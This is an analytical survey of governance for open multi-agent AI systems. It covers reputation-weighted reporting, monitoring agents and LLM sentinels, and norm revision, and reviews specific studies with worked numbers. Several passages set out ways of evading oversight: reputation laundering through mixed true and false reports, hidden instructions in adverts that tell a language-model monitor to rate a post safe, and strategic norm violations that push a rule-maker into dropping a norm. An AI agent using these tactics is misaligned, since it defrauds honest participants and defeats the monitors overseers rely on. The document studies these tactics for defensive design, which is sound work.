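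A marketing agent with four upheld reports and two rejected ones has a reputation of $6/9 \approx 0.67$ under RepVote, the same as when it started. If each rejected report counted three times, with no escalation, its reputation would be $6/13 \approx 0.46$. Under EscRepVote it is $6/16 = 0.375$, so a single report from this agent no longer triggers a check.

### Mixing true and false reports

The example also shows how to defeat RepVote. An agent can report two obvious scams, falsely accuse an honest kettle seller and repeat the pattern indefinitely without falling below its initial reputation. Ye and Steinhardt call this reputation laundering. The table shows how many upheld reports an agent needs to stay at $2/3$ under each rule.

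| Rejected reports | RepVote | Fixed penalty of 3 | EscRepVote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| 2 | 4 | 12 | 18 |
| 3 | 6 | 18 | 36 |
| 10 | 20 | 60 | 330 |

An agent that files 100 reports can have 33 rejected under RepVote and 14 under the fixed penalty, but only five under EscRepVote. Those five require at least 90 upheld reports, and finding that many violations helps the platform. However, the calculation treats all reports alike. An agent could build its reputation by reporting trivial offences, then use it to accuse its strongest competitor.

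Escalation can also harm honest reporters, which Ye and Steinhardt do not discuss. They prove that an agent's reputation under EscRepVote eventually falls towards zero if any fixed share of its reports is false, however small. But the formula counts rejections, and the verifier will sometimes reject an accurate report. If it rejects one in ten of an honest agent's reports, the agent's reputation after 30 reports (27 upheld, three rejected) will be about 0.60. That is lower than the reputation of a newcomer that has never reported anyone, and it will keep falling. The most diligent reporters would reach this point first. A platform that ran for years would probably have to let old rejections expire, which would also let dishonest reporters recover their reputations by waiting.

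### How well the mechanisms worked

A good mechanism removes violators and keeps everyone else. After each round, Ye and Steinhardt calculated the share of violators the system had removed and the share of compliant agents it had removed by mistake. Plotting the first share against the second gives a curve for the whole simulation. Their score, the *normalised AUC*, divides the area under this curve by the area that random removals would give over the same range of mistaken removals. A score of 1 is no better than chance, and higher scores are better.

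For instance, suppose a mechanism removes violators and compliant agents in a constant ratio until it has removed 60% of violators and 20% of compliant agents. The area under its curve is $\tfrac{1}{2}\times 0.2\times 0.6 = 0.06$, random removal would give $\tfrac{1}{2}\times 0.2\times 0.2 = 0.02$, and the score is 3. A mechanism that removed only 6% of violators and 2% of compliant agents would also score 3, so a mechanism can score well even if it removes few violators. It can also score well while making many mistakes. On the earlier example platform, with 20 adversarial agents among 1,000, the first mechanism would remove 12 adversarial agents and 196 compliant ones.

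| Environment | Bad agents | Naive | Checked | Backfire | RepVote | EscRepVote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marketing | Fine-tuned | 1.33 | 1.89 | 1.95 | 2.30 | 2.76 |
| Marketing | Told to win | 1.97 | 3.38 | 1.73 | 3.26 | 3.25 |
| Marketing | Abuse hinted | 1.14 | 1.89 | 2.13 | 2.22 | 2.43 |
| Marketing | Told to abuse reports | 0.91 | 1.34 | 3.00 | 1.63 | 1.94 |
| Chatbot | Fine-tuned | 1.10 | 1.89 | 0.72 | 1.41 | 2.39 |
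| Chatbot | Told to win | 2.18 | 5.07 | 3.87 | 3.35 | 3.93 |
| Chatbot | Abuse hinted | 1.05 | 2.15 | 5.80 | 3.16 | 4.16 |
| Chatbot | Told to abuse reports | 0.74 | 1.36 | 6.83 | 1.62 | 1.83 |
| Fishery | Fine-tuned | 3.14 | 3.76 | 4.23 | 7.65 | 4.47 |
| Fishery | Told to win | 0.81 | 1.24 | 1.62 | 1.25 | 1.91 |
| Fishery | Abuse hinted | 0.97 | 1.15 | 2.00 | 1.52 | 1.77 |
| Fishery | Told to abuse reports | 0.92 | 0.92 | 2.45 | 1.56 | 2.23 |

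Checking reports helped in every setting but one, where the published scores are equal. EscRepVote came first or second in 11 of the 12 settings, and its lowest score was 1.77.

Backfire performed best in more settings than any other mechanism, including five of the six where the prompt hinted at abuse or demanded it. In those six settings, bad agents filed so many false reports that removing the reporters mostly removed bad agents. But with the fine-tuned chatbot agents, Backfire scored 0.72, the lowest score in the table and worse than random removal. Ye and Steinhardt attribute its weakness to occasional mistakes by good agents and the verifier, any of which can get a good agent removed.

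The scoring may be a little unfair to Backfire. The marketing norms cover advertisements but not false reports, so an agent that lied only in its reports could count as compliant, and removing it would then count as an error.

Filtering reports by reputation was also meant to reduce verification work. EscRepVote used up to 37% less of the verifier's computation than Checked in eight settings, but up to 71% more in the other four.

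Small differences between the scores mean little, so the exact rankings are unreliable. Ye and Steinhardt give no margins of error, and in a separate test with four seeds, EscRepVote scored 3.40 against the fine-tuned marketing agents instead of 2.76. In one chatbot setting, raising the penalty factor from 3 to 5 to 7 took the score from 3.13 to 6.61 and back to 3.64. Swings like this, which Ye and Steinhardt attribute to chance, are larger than most of the gaps between EscRepVote and the runner-up or the winner. It is more believable that EscRepVote comfortably beat random removal against every kind of bad agent, which makes it a sensible choice for an operator that does not know which kind it will face.

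The 2026 programme of the machine-learning conference ICML includes Ye and Steinhardt's paper, but no independent group appears to have repeated the simulations yet.

### Peers report, a central verifier decides

Every mechanism except Naive combines peer monitoring with a dedicated verifier, which must rule on a report before any agent loses its place. Reputation affects only how often the verifier has to rule, and therefore how many chances it has to make a mistake.

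The verifier is the weakest part of the design. It receives no description of the product, so it can only judge whether a claim sounds deceptive. It also reads the reporter's text, so a clever false report might persuade it or contain hidden instructions to uphold the complaint. Ye and Steinhardt acknowledge that they did not test attacks on the verifier.

Agents may be able to cope with false reports even when nothing guarantees that reports are true. In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026), language-model agents shared gossip about one another, with no such guarantee, and used it to decide whom to cooperate with. Two attackers never cooperated, praised each other and spread false criticism of the rest. With most of the language models tested, the ordinary agents still earned more than the attackers, because the capable ones compared reports and discounted the invented criticism. But these attackers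 were easier to detect because they never cooperated. An attacker that dealt fairly with everyone and lied only about its rivals, like the spies in EigenTrust that lied only in their ratings, would be much harder to discredit.

Ye and Steinhardt's simulations also provide little evidence on whether a reputation system discourages false reports. The instructions told agents that a report might get its target banned, but not that a rejected report could harm the reporter. Agents also weren't told whose reports the verifier had upheld. An agent under EscRepVote could lose nearly all its influence without being told, so it had no reason to become more honest. The improvement over Checked therefore came mainly from ignoring unreliable reporters. A platform that published its penalties might see fewer false reports, but it would also reveal exactly how many true reports agents need to offset a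 false one. Penalties would also discourage honest agents from reporting doubtful cases, and these mechanisms don't reward them for taking that risk.

The largest gap for an open system is that no agents joined after the start, and those that the system removed could not return. On a real platform, an agent whose reputation had fallen to 0.375 could abandon its account, rejoin with the newcomer's $2/3$, and trigger a check with its first report. Lowering the initial reputation would remove that advantage, but the verifier would then ignore first reports from honest newcomers, who may be the main victims of an established group of liars. EigenTrust starts newcomers at zero and compensates by sending 10% of downloads to peers with no trust. Kamvar and colleagues point out that an attacker can flood this group with new identities and crowd out the honest newcomers, unless creating an identity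 takes money or effort.

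## Dedicated monitoring agents

Some dedicated monitors look for offences themselves. A *gatekeeper* checks every action before it takes effect, and a *patrol* works among the agents and checks a sample of what they do. A *judge* rules only on what others bring to it. The verifier in Ye and Steinhardt's simulations works this way, doing nothing until an agent files a report. Researchers had designed systems close to all three types by 2006.

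### The gatekeeper

Esteva, Rosell and colleagues (2004), in *AMELI*, describe software for running an *electronic institution*, an environment where agents interact only through messages that fit a published set of rules. Every agent that enters gets a *governor*, a separate agent that handles all its messages. A *scene manager* runs each activity, such as an auction. A bid goes through these steps:

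1. The trader sends the bid to its governor, which forwards it to the scene manager.
2. The scene manager checks whether the rules allow that bid at that point in the auction.
3. If they do, the scene manager updates its record of the auction and sends the bid to the recipients' governors, which deliver it.
4. If they don't, nobody receives the bid, and the governor tells the trader that it failed.

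In the paper's example, a buyer called BIGWire asks for 0 units at 18 euros. The scene manager rejects the request, so it has no effect on the auction.

AMELI's governors can block forbidden messages, but they cannot make an agent keep a promise, so they only track its obligations. For example, when a buyer accepts an offer, its governor records an obligation to pay and deletes that record once the buyer has paid.

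AMELI's checks are simple because they cover only the form and timing of messages. It would deliver a false claim about a kettle if the message was well formed. A gatekeeper for a marketing platform would also have to judge the content of each post, which takes much more computation.

### The patrol

Dellarocas and Klein (2000), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Domain-Independent Fault Handling Services in Open Multi-Agent Systems*, used monitors called *sentinels* in a system where agents contract out work. An agent with a task invites bids and awards the task to the best bidder, which may subcontract parts of it in the same way.

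When an agent joins, it states which set of interaction rules it uses. The monitoring service looks up how those rules commonly fail and creates sentinels to watch for the symptoms. The sentinels follow the messages between agents and question agents directly when necessary. If they find a symptom, the service looks for the cause and chooses a remedy. To deal with fraud, for instance, it would record which agents repeatedly failed to deliver promised work and then remove them. Dellarocas and Klein credit the idea of sentinels to Hägg (1996), whose version needed adapting to each new application.

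There are two arguments for giving this work to dedicated monitoring agents, or sentinels, rather than to peers. An agent may not accept a peer's authority to shut it down, and some failures are visible only from an overview of the system. For example, long, unimportant tasks may occupy every subcontractor when urgent ones arrive. No agent has broken a rule, but a sentinel can find the problem by comparing the priority of the waiting tasks with that of the tasks in progress.

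Dellarocas and Klein tested the service on agents that died partway through a task. In the comparison system, each contractor waited for its deadline to pass and then invited new bids. With long tasks and long chains of subcontractors, this waiting made the average completion time between six and seven times as long as it was without failures. With sentinels, it was at most about 1.6 to 2.2 times as long.

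The sentinels did slightly worse when tasks were short and subcontractors were scarce. Three contractors could need up to 14 subcontractors each, but only 16 were available. Detecting a death early saved little time and sent more contractors looking for the same few subcontractors. A monitor's correct detections can therefore reduce performance if the system lacks the resources to act on them.

The experiment shows the value of detecting failures quickly, but not whether sentinels can catch fraud, because a dead agent does not try to hide its failure. An agent that lies about its kettle will still answer when a sentinel asks whether the agent is running.

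### The judge

In the system that Lopes Cardoso and Oliveira (2006), in *Institutional Reality and Norms*, designed for business contracts, agents deal with one another freely. The institution that monitors the contracts sees only the messages that agents send to it. Suppose a customer must pay within 30 days of receiving some goods. The institution handles the obligation as follows:

1. It does not accept the customer's word that it has paid. It requires either a certificate from a bank or matching statements from the customer and the vendor.
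2. If it receives this evidence before the deadline, it records that the customer has met the obligation.
3. If the deadline passes without the evidence, it records a violation.
4. It then imposes any further obligation that the contract specifies. It can also lower the customer's reputation or refuse to register new contracts for it.

This puts the burden of proof on the agent that owes something. If a customer pays a dishonest vendor without using the bank and the vendor denies receiving the payment, the customer is in violation. In his doctoral thesis, Lopes Cardoso also lets the other party to an obligation help monitor it.

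The method works well for payments and deliveries because banks and delivery services already keep records of them. For a claim about how fast a kettle boils, the judge would need a certificate from a testing laboratory, and somebody would have to pay for the test.

### How much to check

If 10,000 agents each take 50 actions a day, a gatekeeper must make 500,000 checks a day. If one action in 1,000 leads to a report, a judge must decide only 500 cases a day but misses everything that nobody reports. A patrol's workload depends on the share of actions it checks.

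Suppose a patrol checks a random 5% of actions and always recognises an offence when it checks one. On average, an agent commits $1/0.05 = 20$ offences before the patrol catches it. At two offences a day, this takes ten days. The agent's chance of escaping for 30 days, during which it commits 60 offences, is

$$(1-0.05)^{60} \approx 0.046.$$

The patrol deters an offence if the expected penalty is greater than the gain. If $p$ is the chance of detection, $S$ the sanction and $g$ the gain from one offence, the condition is

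$$p \times S > g.$$

At 5% sampling, the sanction must therefore be more than 20 times the gain. The table shows how these figures change with the sampling rate.

| Actions checked | Checks a day | Average time to catch the agent | Chance of escaping for 30 days | Sanction must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5,000 | 50 days | 55% | 100 times the gain |
| 5% | 25,000 | 10 days | 4.6% | 20 times the gain |
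| 10% | 50,000 | 5 days | 0.2% | 10 times the gain |
| 100% | 500,000 | First offence | 0% | The gain |

A gatekeeper that blocks an offence also prevents the agent from gaining by it, so little or no sanction is needed. A patrol usually finds the offence after the agent has profited. If the patrol can only exclude the agent, $S$ is what the agent loses by leaving, which may be very little if the agent can return under another name.

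A patrol can deter violations with fewer checks if it checks actions more often when breaking a norm would gain the agent more. Criado and Such give the example of traffic authorities, which install a few speed cameras at critical places because cameras are expensive to install and run. Suppose the largest available sanction is 100 units, and breaking a norm would gain an agent 1 unit for 90% of its actions and 20 units for the other 10%. Deterrence then requires checking slightly more than 1% of the low-gain actions and 20% of the high-gain ones, or about 14,500 checks a day. Checking all actions at the same rate would require more than 100,000.

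The operator can publish these rates, but agents must not be able to predict which actions the patrol will check. The operator also has to recognise the profitable opportunities in advance, which is difficult when agents keep inventing new ways to cheat.

### Language models as overseers

A language model can judge content that the earlier systems had to ignore. *Sentinel Agents for Secure and Trustworthy Agentic AI in Multi-Agent Systems* (Gosmar and Dahl, 2025) describes several ways to deploy one as a monitor, or sentinel. A *proxy* is a gatekeeper that all messages pass through. A *sidecar* runs beside a single agent and checks that agent's messages. A *continuous listener* receives a copy of every message but cannot block any before delivery. Every sentinel reports to a separate coordinator, which decides whether to isolate the offending agent.

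Gosmar and Dahl tested a listener on 1,000 artificial messages from a travel-planning system. Half were attacks, including attempts to steal data, impersonate other agents or insert hidden instructions. Gemma 4 12B, the best model tested, caught 419 of the 500 attacks and wrongly flagged 57 of the 500 harmless messages. It caught all 180 easy attacks but only 93 of the 135 hard ones. A set of fixed rules caught 130 attacks, all easy, and wrongly flagged 50 harmless messages.

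A monitor can also save computation by using simple rules to choose which actions the language model examines. *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (2026) tested this on OpenAgentSafety, a set of safe and unsafe agent runs. Its auditor flagged a run after judging one action malicious or three suspicious. The table gives Gosmar and Dahl's results per message and the auditor's results per run. Language models process text in units called word fragments.

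| Monitor | Attacks or unsafe runs caught | Harmless cases flagged | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages, fixed rules | 26% | 10% | Under 0.1 milliseconds per message |
| Messages, Gemma 4 12B | 84% | 11% | 9.5 seconds per message |
| Messages, Qwen3 8B | 43% | 2% | 5.6 seconds per message |
| Runs, full audit | 81.5% | 11.8% | 47,800 word fragments per run |
| Runs, audit limited by untuned rules | 37.0% | 13.2% | 34,000 word fragments per run |
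| Runs, audit limited by tuned rules | 72.8% | 5.9% | 14,600 word fragments per run |

The tuned rules cut the amount of text by 69% and halved the false alarms, but the auditor missed more unsafe runs. Some of the improvement may come from the auditor's instructions, which a language model tuned at the same time. The poor result with untuned rules shows that choosing the wrong actions to examine can remove most of the benefit of sampling.

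Settings matter as much as the choice of model. Qwen3 missed many attacks because it gave them risk scores below the thresholds for flagging. Gosmar and Dahl used half of the messages to choose thresholds 40% lower than the originals. On the other half, the new thresholds raised Qwen3's detection rate from 40% to 69% and its false alarm rate from 1.6% to 4.1%.

On the platform with 500,000 actions a day, checking every action with Gemma at the speed Gosmar and Dahl measured would take about 55 laptops running around the clock. Checking a 5% sample would take three. The delay of nearly ten seconds may be acceptable before an advertisement appears, but not in a fast exchange of messages. Gosmar and Dahl recommend this kind of inspection only for monitors that do not hold messages back.

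False alarms are a bigger problem than computing time. Suppose 200 of the 10,000 agents offend twice a day. A 5% sample would include 20 of their 400 offences, and Gemma would catch about 17. At the false-alarm rate in the test, it would also flag about 2,850 harmless actions. Gosmar and Dahl made many of the test's harmless messages look suspicious, so the rate on ordinary traffic may be much lower. But even a rate of 1% would produce 250 false alarms a day.

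These tests also provide little evidence about detecting offences that develop over several messages. Almost all the conversations in Gosmar and Dahl's main test contained a single message. In a smaller test with longer conversations, a simple check of agents' behaviour caught 40 of 50 attacks but also flagged 25 of 50 harmless conversations, because it could not distinguish legitimate repeated questions from attempts to extract information. Gosmar and Dahl did not test whether a sentinel could detect agents working together, although they give this as a main reason for having one.

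The guardian in *ORBIT* (2026) deals with slower attacks by keeping each agent's full history and rereading it whenever the agent sends a message or uses a tool. The amount of text it processes rises quickly. If an agent sends 50 messages of 100 tokens (word fragments) each, a monitor that reads each message once processes 5,000 tokens, while one that rereads the whole history each time processes 127,500.

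### Effects on ordinary work

A monitor may also interfere with agents that are doing nothing wrong. *Benchmarking the Robustness of Agentic Systems to Adversarially-Induced Harms* (2025) tested a guardian that intercepts messages between agents and stops the whole task if it detects an adversary. The guardian reduced the success rate of attacks with every language model tested, although some attacks still succeeded. When no adversary was present, another language model rated the agents' plans 3.67 out of 5 with the guardian and 3.56 without it, not a significant difference.

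Stopping the whole system in response to misbehaviour is reasonable when a small team can start again, but on an open platform it would let one agent halt everyone's business by openly breaking the rules.

Removing only the suspect causes less disruption, but Xu and colleagues point out that a team may depend on the missing agent's specialised work. Their monitor instead keeps the agent in the team and corrects its internal activations. On average, teams completed 98% of their tasks and attacks succeeded 4% of the time. The monitor wrongly flagged 4% to 7% of harmless cases, compared with 20% to 26% for G-Safeguard. On an open platform, correction would require even more access than detection, because the operator would have to alter other firms' models as well as read them.

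### Objections and replies

The usual objection to a separate monitor is its cost. Defenders reply that peer monitoring also has costs, because every developer has to build and maintain it. In Dellarocas and Klein's system, ordinary agents only had to answer a sentinel's questions and, when instructed, cancel a task and invite new bids. The defenders' argument is good on development costs but weaker on running costs, because someone still has to pay for the central monitor to examine agents' actions.

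A gatekeeper that fails can also stop the whole system. Gosmar and Dahl address this by balancing the traffic so that it does not all depend on one proxy. An operator can also spread AMELI over several machines, although Esteva and colleagues suggest this for handling more agents, not for surviving failures. Extra machines do not protect against a mistake in the rules, because every part of AMELI loads the same rules. If a listener fails, messages keep flowing unchecked. Dellarocas and Klein left failures of their own monitoring service to future work.

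Privacy is harder to protect. A proxy on a marketing platform could read every message that rival firms' agents send through it, including the prices they offer customers. Gosmar and Dahl propose that sentinels remove personal data and keep anonymised logs. A sidecar can check messages on the agent's own machine, but a firm that hosts its own monitor could tamper with it. Lopes Cardoso and Oliveira's judge needs the least access, since it receives only what agents choose to submit.

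Like Ye and Steinhardt's verifier, a language-model monitor might follow instructions hidden in the text it reads, such as a sentence in an advertisement telling it to rate the post as safe. *ORBIT* adds every message to the history whatever the guardian's verdict, so the guardian would read the hidden sentence again at each later check.

Gosmar and Dahl's sentinels try to keep agents' text separate from the sentinels' own instructions. In the prototype, the model must return a risk score for each type of attack, and the program ignores the model's overall verdict. This limits what a manipulated model can do, but it can still return low scores. Gosmar and Dahl also tested a setup in which two fixed rules could flag a message without using the model. Hidden instructions can't stop a fixed rule from matching, but an attacker can avoid a match by choosing different words.

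The remaining objection is that nobody corrects the monitor. Gosmar and Dahl answer that the system should record every decision, pass doubtful cases to people and have several sentinels agree on important ones. Agreement helps only if the sentinels make different mistakes, and human reviewers would struggle with thousands of false alarms a day. These measures also assume that the monitor is trying to do its job, which a bribed one would not be.

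The operator also needs to know which monitor is making the mistakes. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) gives an example with two agents that remove sensitive text. One makes 500 removals, of which 2% are wrong, and the other makes 2,000, of which 15% are wrong. The combined error rate of 12.4% doesn't show that the second agent made 300 of the 310 mistakes. Separate records for each agent would show this, but only if someone other than the monitors checks a sample of their decisions.

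## Creating and revising norms while the system runs

Even a monitor that makes no mistakes can leave a platform badly governed, because it only checks whether agents follow the existing norms. As the posting limit example showed, harmful conduct may break no norm, and a norm may forbid useful conduct such as a safety warning. Fixing either problem requires changing the norms. Rehák and colleagues gave this task to dedicated agents but described no procedure for it.

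### The maintenance loop

Norm maintenance runs as a loop. The system measures how often it achieves its objective and compares the results when agents obey a norm with the results when they break it. It then proposes a change, puts it into force and measures again.

Suppose the norm is a limit of 20 posts an hour and the objective is that users find an agent's posts useful. The operator records 1,000 cases, each covering one agent for one hour. Agents obeyed the limit in 800 cases and achieved the objective in 720 of them, or 90%. They broke it in 200 cases and achieved the objective in 120, or 60%. Obeying the norm appears to help agents achieve the objective, so a stronger sanction for breaking it may be justified.

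During a product recall, the rates might be 60% for agents that obey the limit and 85% for agents that break it, because many of the extra posts are warnings. A stronger sanction would do harm here, so the operator should change the norm instead, for example by exempting safety warnings. In *Runtime Revision of Norms and Sanctions based on Agent Preferences*, Dell'Anna, Dastani and Dalpiaz (2019) say that a norm has *positive synergy* with the objective if obeying it is associated with more success, and *negative synergy* if breaking it is.

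Synergy is only a correlation, however. The same 1,000 cases might break down like this:

| | Limit obeyed | Limit broken |
|---|---|---|
| Quiet hours | 665 of 700 succeed (95%) | 19 of 20 succeed (95%) |
| Busy hours | 55 of 100 succeed (55%) | 101 of 180 succeed (56%) |

Within each row, the limit makes almost no difference. Agents post more in busy hours, when users are harder to please, and this alone makes the limit look useful. Comparing busy hours only with other busy hours, and quiet hours with quiet ones, avoids the mistake, but it requires a record of which hours were busy.

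### Writing a norm after each conflict

Morales, López-Sánchez and colleagues, in *On-line Automated Synthesis of Compact Normative Systems*, built a central component called IRON that can start with no norms and write them as conflicts occur. Their test case is a road junction where cars collide. At every time step, IRON does the following:

1. It checks for an undesired state, such as a collision. If it finds one, it picks one of the cars involved and looks up what that car saw and did one step earlier. The new norm forbids any car that sees the same thing to do the same.
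2. It scores each existing norm that applied to a car in that step.
3. It merges norms that have worked well, and splits or drops norms that have worked badly.
4. It sends the current norms to all the cars.

A new norm is a guess, since IRON may have picked the wrong car. Whether the norm survives depends on two scores. *Effectiveness* measures how reliably obeying the norm avoids conflicts, and *necessity* measures how often breaking it causes them. With the weights used in the experiment, the evidence from one step is

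$$r_{\text{eff}} = \frac{o_s}{o_s + 5\,o_h} \quad\text{and}\quad r_{\text{nec}} = \frac{2\,b_h}{2\,b_h + b_s}.$$

Here $o_s$ and $o_h$ count the times a car obeyed the norm safely and the times it obeyed but a collision followed. Likewise, $b_s$ and $b_h$ count harmless and harmful breaches. Nine safe cases of obedience and one collision give $9/14 \approx 0.64$ for effectiveness. Each score $\mu$ then moves part of the way towards the new evidence, at a learning rate $\alpha$:

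$$\mu_t = (1-\alpha)\,\mu_{t-1} + \alpha\, r.$$

IRON merges similar norms to keep the set small. It might have separate norms that tell cars to stop for an ambulance, a police car and a fire engine on the left. Once all three have scored well for long enough, IRON replaces them with one norm about emergency vehicles. If a merged norm later does badly, IRON splits it again and drops only the parts that fail. BASE, an earlier system from the same research, created general norms after a single collision. It also combined the scores for effectiveness and necessity into one, so an unnecessary norm could remain because it was effective.

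In the experiment, cars crossed a grid of 20 by 20 cells, and each ignored the norms with a fixed probability. In one run, where that probability was 30%, the first collision came at step 13. By step 1,375, IRON had tried 41 norms and kept five, which then stayed the same for 10,000 steps. One of the five made cars stop behind a car going the same way. Its necessity was only 0.33, because the car in front rarely stopped. A designer willing to accept occasional collisions could remove that norm by raising the necessity threshold.

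IRON settled on a stable set of norms in all 100 runs at each violation rate up to 40%, and in none at 80% or above. BASE did so in 72% of runs at a violation rate of 30%, and never above 40%. Morales and colleagues ignored collisions that followed a violation, so runs counted as stable could still include collisions. At the lower violation rates, the 100 runs produced about 20 different sets of norms, so the agents' final rules depend partly on chance.

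The method requires harm to follow immediately from an action by one of the agents involved. It therefore suits traffic much better than advertising, where a false claim may take customers from honest firms weeks later. Morales and colleagues report that IRON has also worked in a simulated online community, where a conflict was content that many users complained about.

### Adjusting the sanction

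Dell'Anna and colleagues leave the norm alone and change its sanction. Their system learns a *Bayesian network*, which here is a set of probabilities linking the context, compliance and the objective. If agents break the norm in a share $v$ of cases, the posting example gives a success rate of

$$0.9(1-v) + 0.6v = 0.9 - 0.3v.$$

At the current $v = 0.2$, this is 84%. To reach a target of 88%, violations must fall to about 6.7%. The system then uses the amount each type of agent would pay to break the norm. Suppose 8% of agents would pay a fine of up to 1 unit, 6% up to 2 and 6% up to 3, while the rest always comply.

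| Fine | Agents that break the norm | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 84.0% |
| 2 | 12% | 86.4% |
| 3 | 6% | 88.2% |
| 4 | 0% | 90.0% |

Dell'Anna and colleagues tested two strategies for choosing the next fine. The *synergy* strategy uses only the direction of the effect and tries the nearest untried value, so it would raise the fine from 1 to 2 and then to 3. The *sensitivity* strategy also calculates how far violations must fall and goes straight to 3. Neither can reach 95%, because even full compliance achieves only 90%. For that target, the operator would have to rewrite the norm, as does the earlier system in *Runtime Norm Revision using Bayesian Networks* (Dell'Anna, Dastani and Dalpiaz).

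If synergy is negative, both strategies change the fine so that more agents break the norm. In the recall example, the platform would keep a limit while encouraging agents to ignore it. An explicit exemption for warnings would be easier for agents to understand.

The experiment simulated a circular two-lane road with 40 or 100 cars, with or without an obstacle. The objectives were to keep cars moving and laps short. The norm was a speed limit, and the system had to choose a fine from 0 to 3 for each of the four contexts, which gives 256 combinations. Dell'Anna and colleagues tried two speed limits with three mixes of drivers.

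| Search method | Average steps to a good combination |
|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 5.0 |
| Synergy | 14.7 |
| Best search without learned data | 31.5 |
| Worst search without learned data | 209.4 |

The synergy strategy did worse than two of the simpler searches in two of the six scenarios. In the hardest scenarios, the system achieved its objectives only if some cars broke the limit. With light traffic and an obstacle, for example, between 9% and 17% of cars had to break it. A strategy that only pushes compliance up or down can easily overshoot such a range, and an operator that aimed for zero violations would have missed it.

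These results assume that monitors detect every violation and that the system has data on how much drivers would pay to speed. In an open system, firms keep that figure private. Dell'Anna and colleagues also set the target for each scenario after looking at what the 256 combinations achieved, so the experiment is better evidence of how fast the search is than of how well the resulting fines would work on a real road.

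### Changing the protocol

Rehák and colleagues also suggested changing protocols after detecting adversarial actions. A protocol sets the steps agents must follow, whereas a norm governs what they may do. After finding invented claims about boiling times, the platform could require every claim about boiling times to include a laboratory's certificate number, and its software could reject posts without one. The platform would not need to identify the liars, because the requirement would apply to everyone, including those its detector had missed.

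But honest firms have to follow the new steps too. The detector in the earlier example flagged 67 of 1,000 agents, of which 49 were innocent. If a place on the platform is worth 10 units a week, excluding everyone flagged costs innocent firms 490 units a week. A protocol that costs each of the 980 honest agents half a unit a week has the same total cost, although no firm loses its business. If the protocol costs each agent less than that, it harms innocent firms less overall than exclusion based on doubtful flags. It may still burden small firms more, because a laboratory charges them as much as large ones.

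*Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* (2026) proposes a verifier that must give agents reasons, an appeal and a remedy. On the marketing platform, a small firm could appeal for a cheaper form of proof. The proposal is a research agenda, so its effect on honest agents is not yet known.

### Norms without a legislator

IRON and the sanction-revising system both need a central component that sees what all the agents do. The agents in *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues, 2021) work without one. They share only a public record of opportunities to punish, which includes what the potential punisher saw and whether it punished.

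Each agent uses the record to train a *classifier*, a neural network that predicts whether the group would punish what the agent sees. The agent receives an internal reward for punishing when the classifier predicts punishment, and a penalty twice as large for punishing when the classifier doesn't. The agent also learns from ordinary rewards, so it comes to avoid behaviour that others punish.

In one of the two games, agents eat berries and can replant them as red, green or blue. Each colour grows faster the more of the field it covers, so agents do best if they agree on one. Half of the agents get double the reward from red berries and the other half from green, and all would rather eat than plant. An agent takes on the colour it last planted and tends to turn grey after eating, which makes free riders easy to spot.

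Over 20 runs, agents with classifiers usually made one colour dominant and earned more than agents without them. Agents with classifiers also did better in the second game, where they had to agree on which of two kinds of pollution to clean up. The amount of punishment didn't fall in either game, so the improvement came from how agents used it.

The same process can entrench a bad norm. Suppose agents happen to plant a lot of blue early on and punish those that don't. The classifiers learn that the group approves of blue, so agents punish other colours more, which leads them to plant more blue. Every agent prefers red or green to blue, but one that switches alone gets punished and cannot make its own colour grow well. Vinitsky and colleagues call this a bandwagon effect, and some of their runs ended with mostly blue fields. After a few early complaints on a marketing platform, newcomers could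 similarly learn to punish price comparisons, even if most firms would rather allow them.

Vinitsky and colleagues had to stop the classifiers learning partway through training, which makes such a norm difficult to revise. When the classifiers kept learning in the pollution game, earnings rose and then fell sharply. One possible reason is that agents stop doing what others punish, so the classifier receives no more examples and stops predicting the group's disapproval. Freezing the classifier avoids this but prevents it from adapting when circumstances change. The method also relies on developers giving their agents an internal reward for punishing the same behaviour as the group, which a self-interested firm has little reason to do.

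### Agents that amend their own rules

Language-model agents can discuss a rule before they adopt it. *Internal vs. External* (Niranjani, Kumar and Tan, 2026) compares rules made this way with rules imposed from outside. In the *deliberation* condition, six agents started with a blank constitution. Every ten turns, each agent could propose up to two amendments, which needed a majority vote to pass. In the *evolution* condition, a search program wrote the rules beforehand and they stayed fixed. The search method comes from *Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination* (2026), which represents a constitution as plain-language rules in order of priority. A control group had no constitution.

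In one of the three games, a public goods game, each agent received 10 tokens a round and chose how many to put into a pool, which the game multiplied by $m$ and split equally. At $m = 1.5$ with six players, each token contributed returned 1.5 tokens to the group but only 0.25 to the contributor. An agent could also spend one token to make another lose three.

The evolved rules required agents to contribute all 10 tokens and punish anyone who contributed less. They scored 0.47 on a measure that combined productivity, survival and harm, while deliberation scored 0.38. Niranjani and colleagues then kept the evolved rules but lowered $m$ to 0.75, so every contribution lost a quarter of its value. The evolved rules still made everyone contribute and scored 0.48, below both deliberation (0.54) and the control group with no rules (0.51).

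The result is clearer evidence that leaving rules unrevised is dangerous than that self-government is superior. The deliberating agents knew the new multiplier and kept amending their rules, while the search had finished before the game began. A dedicated agent that reran the search after the change might have done just as well. Niranjani and colleagues suggest combining the two methods by having agents amend a constitution that the search has drafted.

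They also report that deliberating agents never proposed paying to punish one another in any of the 30 runs across the three games, and conclude that self-governing groups are reluctant to legislate sanctions against their own members. That conclusion is too broad, because their examples of deliberated rules include a 5% penalty for low contributions. The agents accepted the idea of a penalty but did not arrange for anyone to bear the cost of imposing it, a problem known as second-order free riding. All the agents ran on the same language model, and agents running on other models might make different rules.

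*Emergence World* (2026) gives agents more to amend. Its simulated city starts with a five-article constitution that is explicitly open to revision, and agents must vote on proposals at a town hall. Under the rules, an agent also loses its influence over the city's resources if it makes no tangible progress towards its goals. On a commercial platform, a similar rule would favour established firms over newcomers.

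### Steering the rule-maker

Agents that know norms respond to their conduct can misbehave in order to change them. An agent that wants to get rid of a useful norm can break it many times in situations where this does no harm. With IRON's weights, a little over eight harmless violations for each harmful one bring the evidence that the norm is necessary below 0.2, the level at which IRON starts to drop norms. The agent can then profit from the harm that the norm used to prevent. The cars in the IRON experiment broke norms at random, and Morales and colleagues expected rational violations to be more informative, which would be true if agents broke a norm only where it served no purpose.

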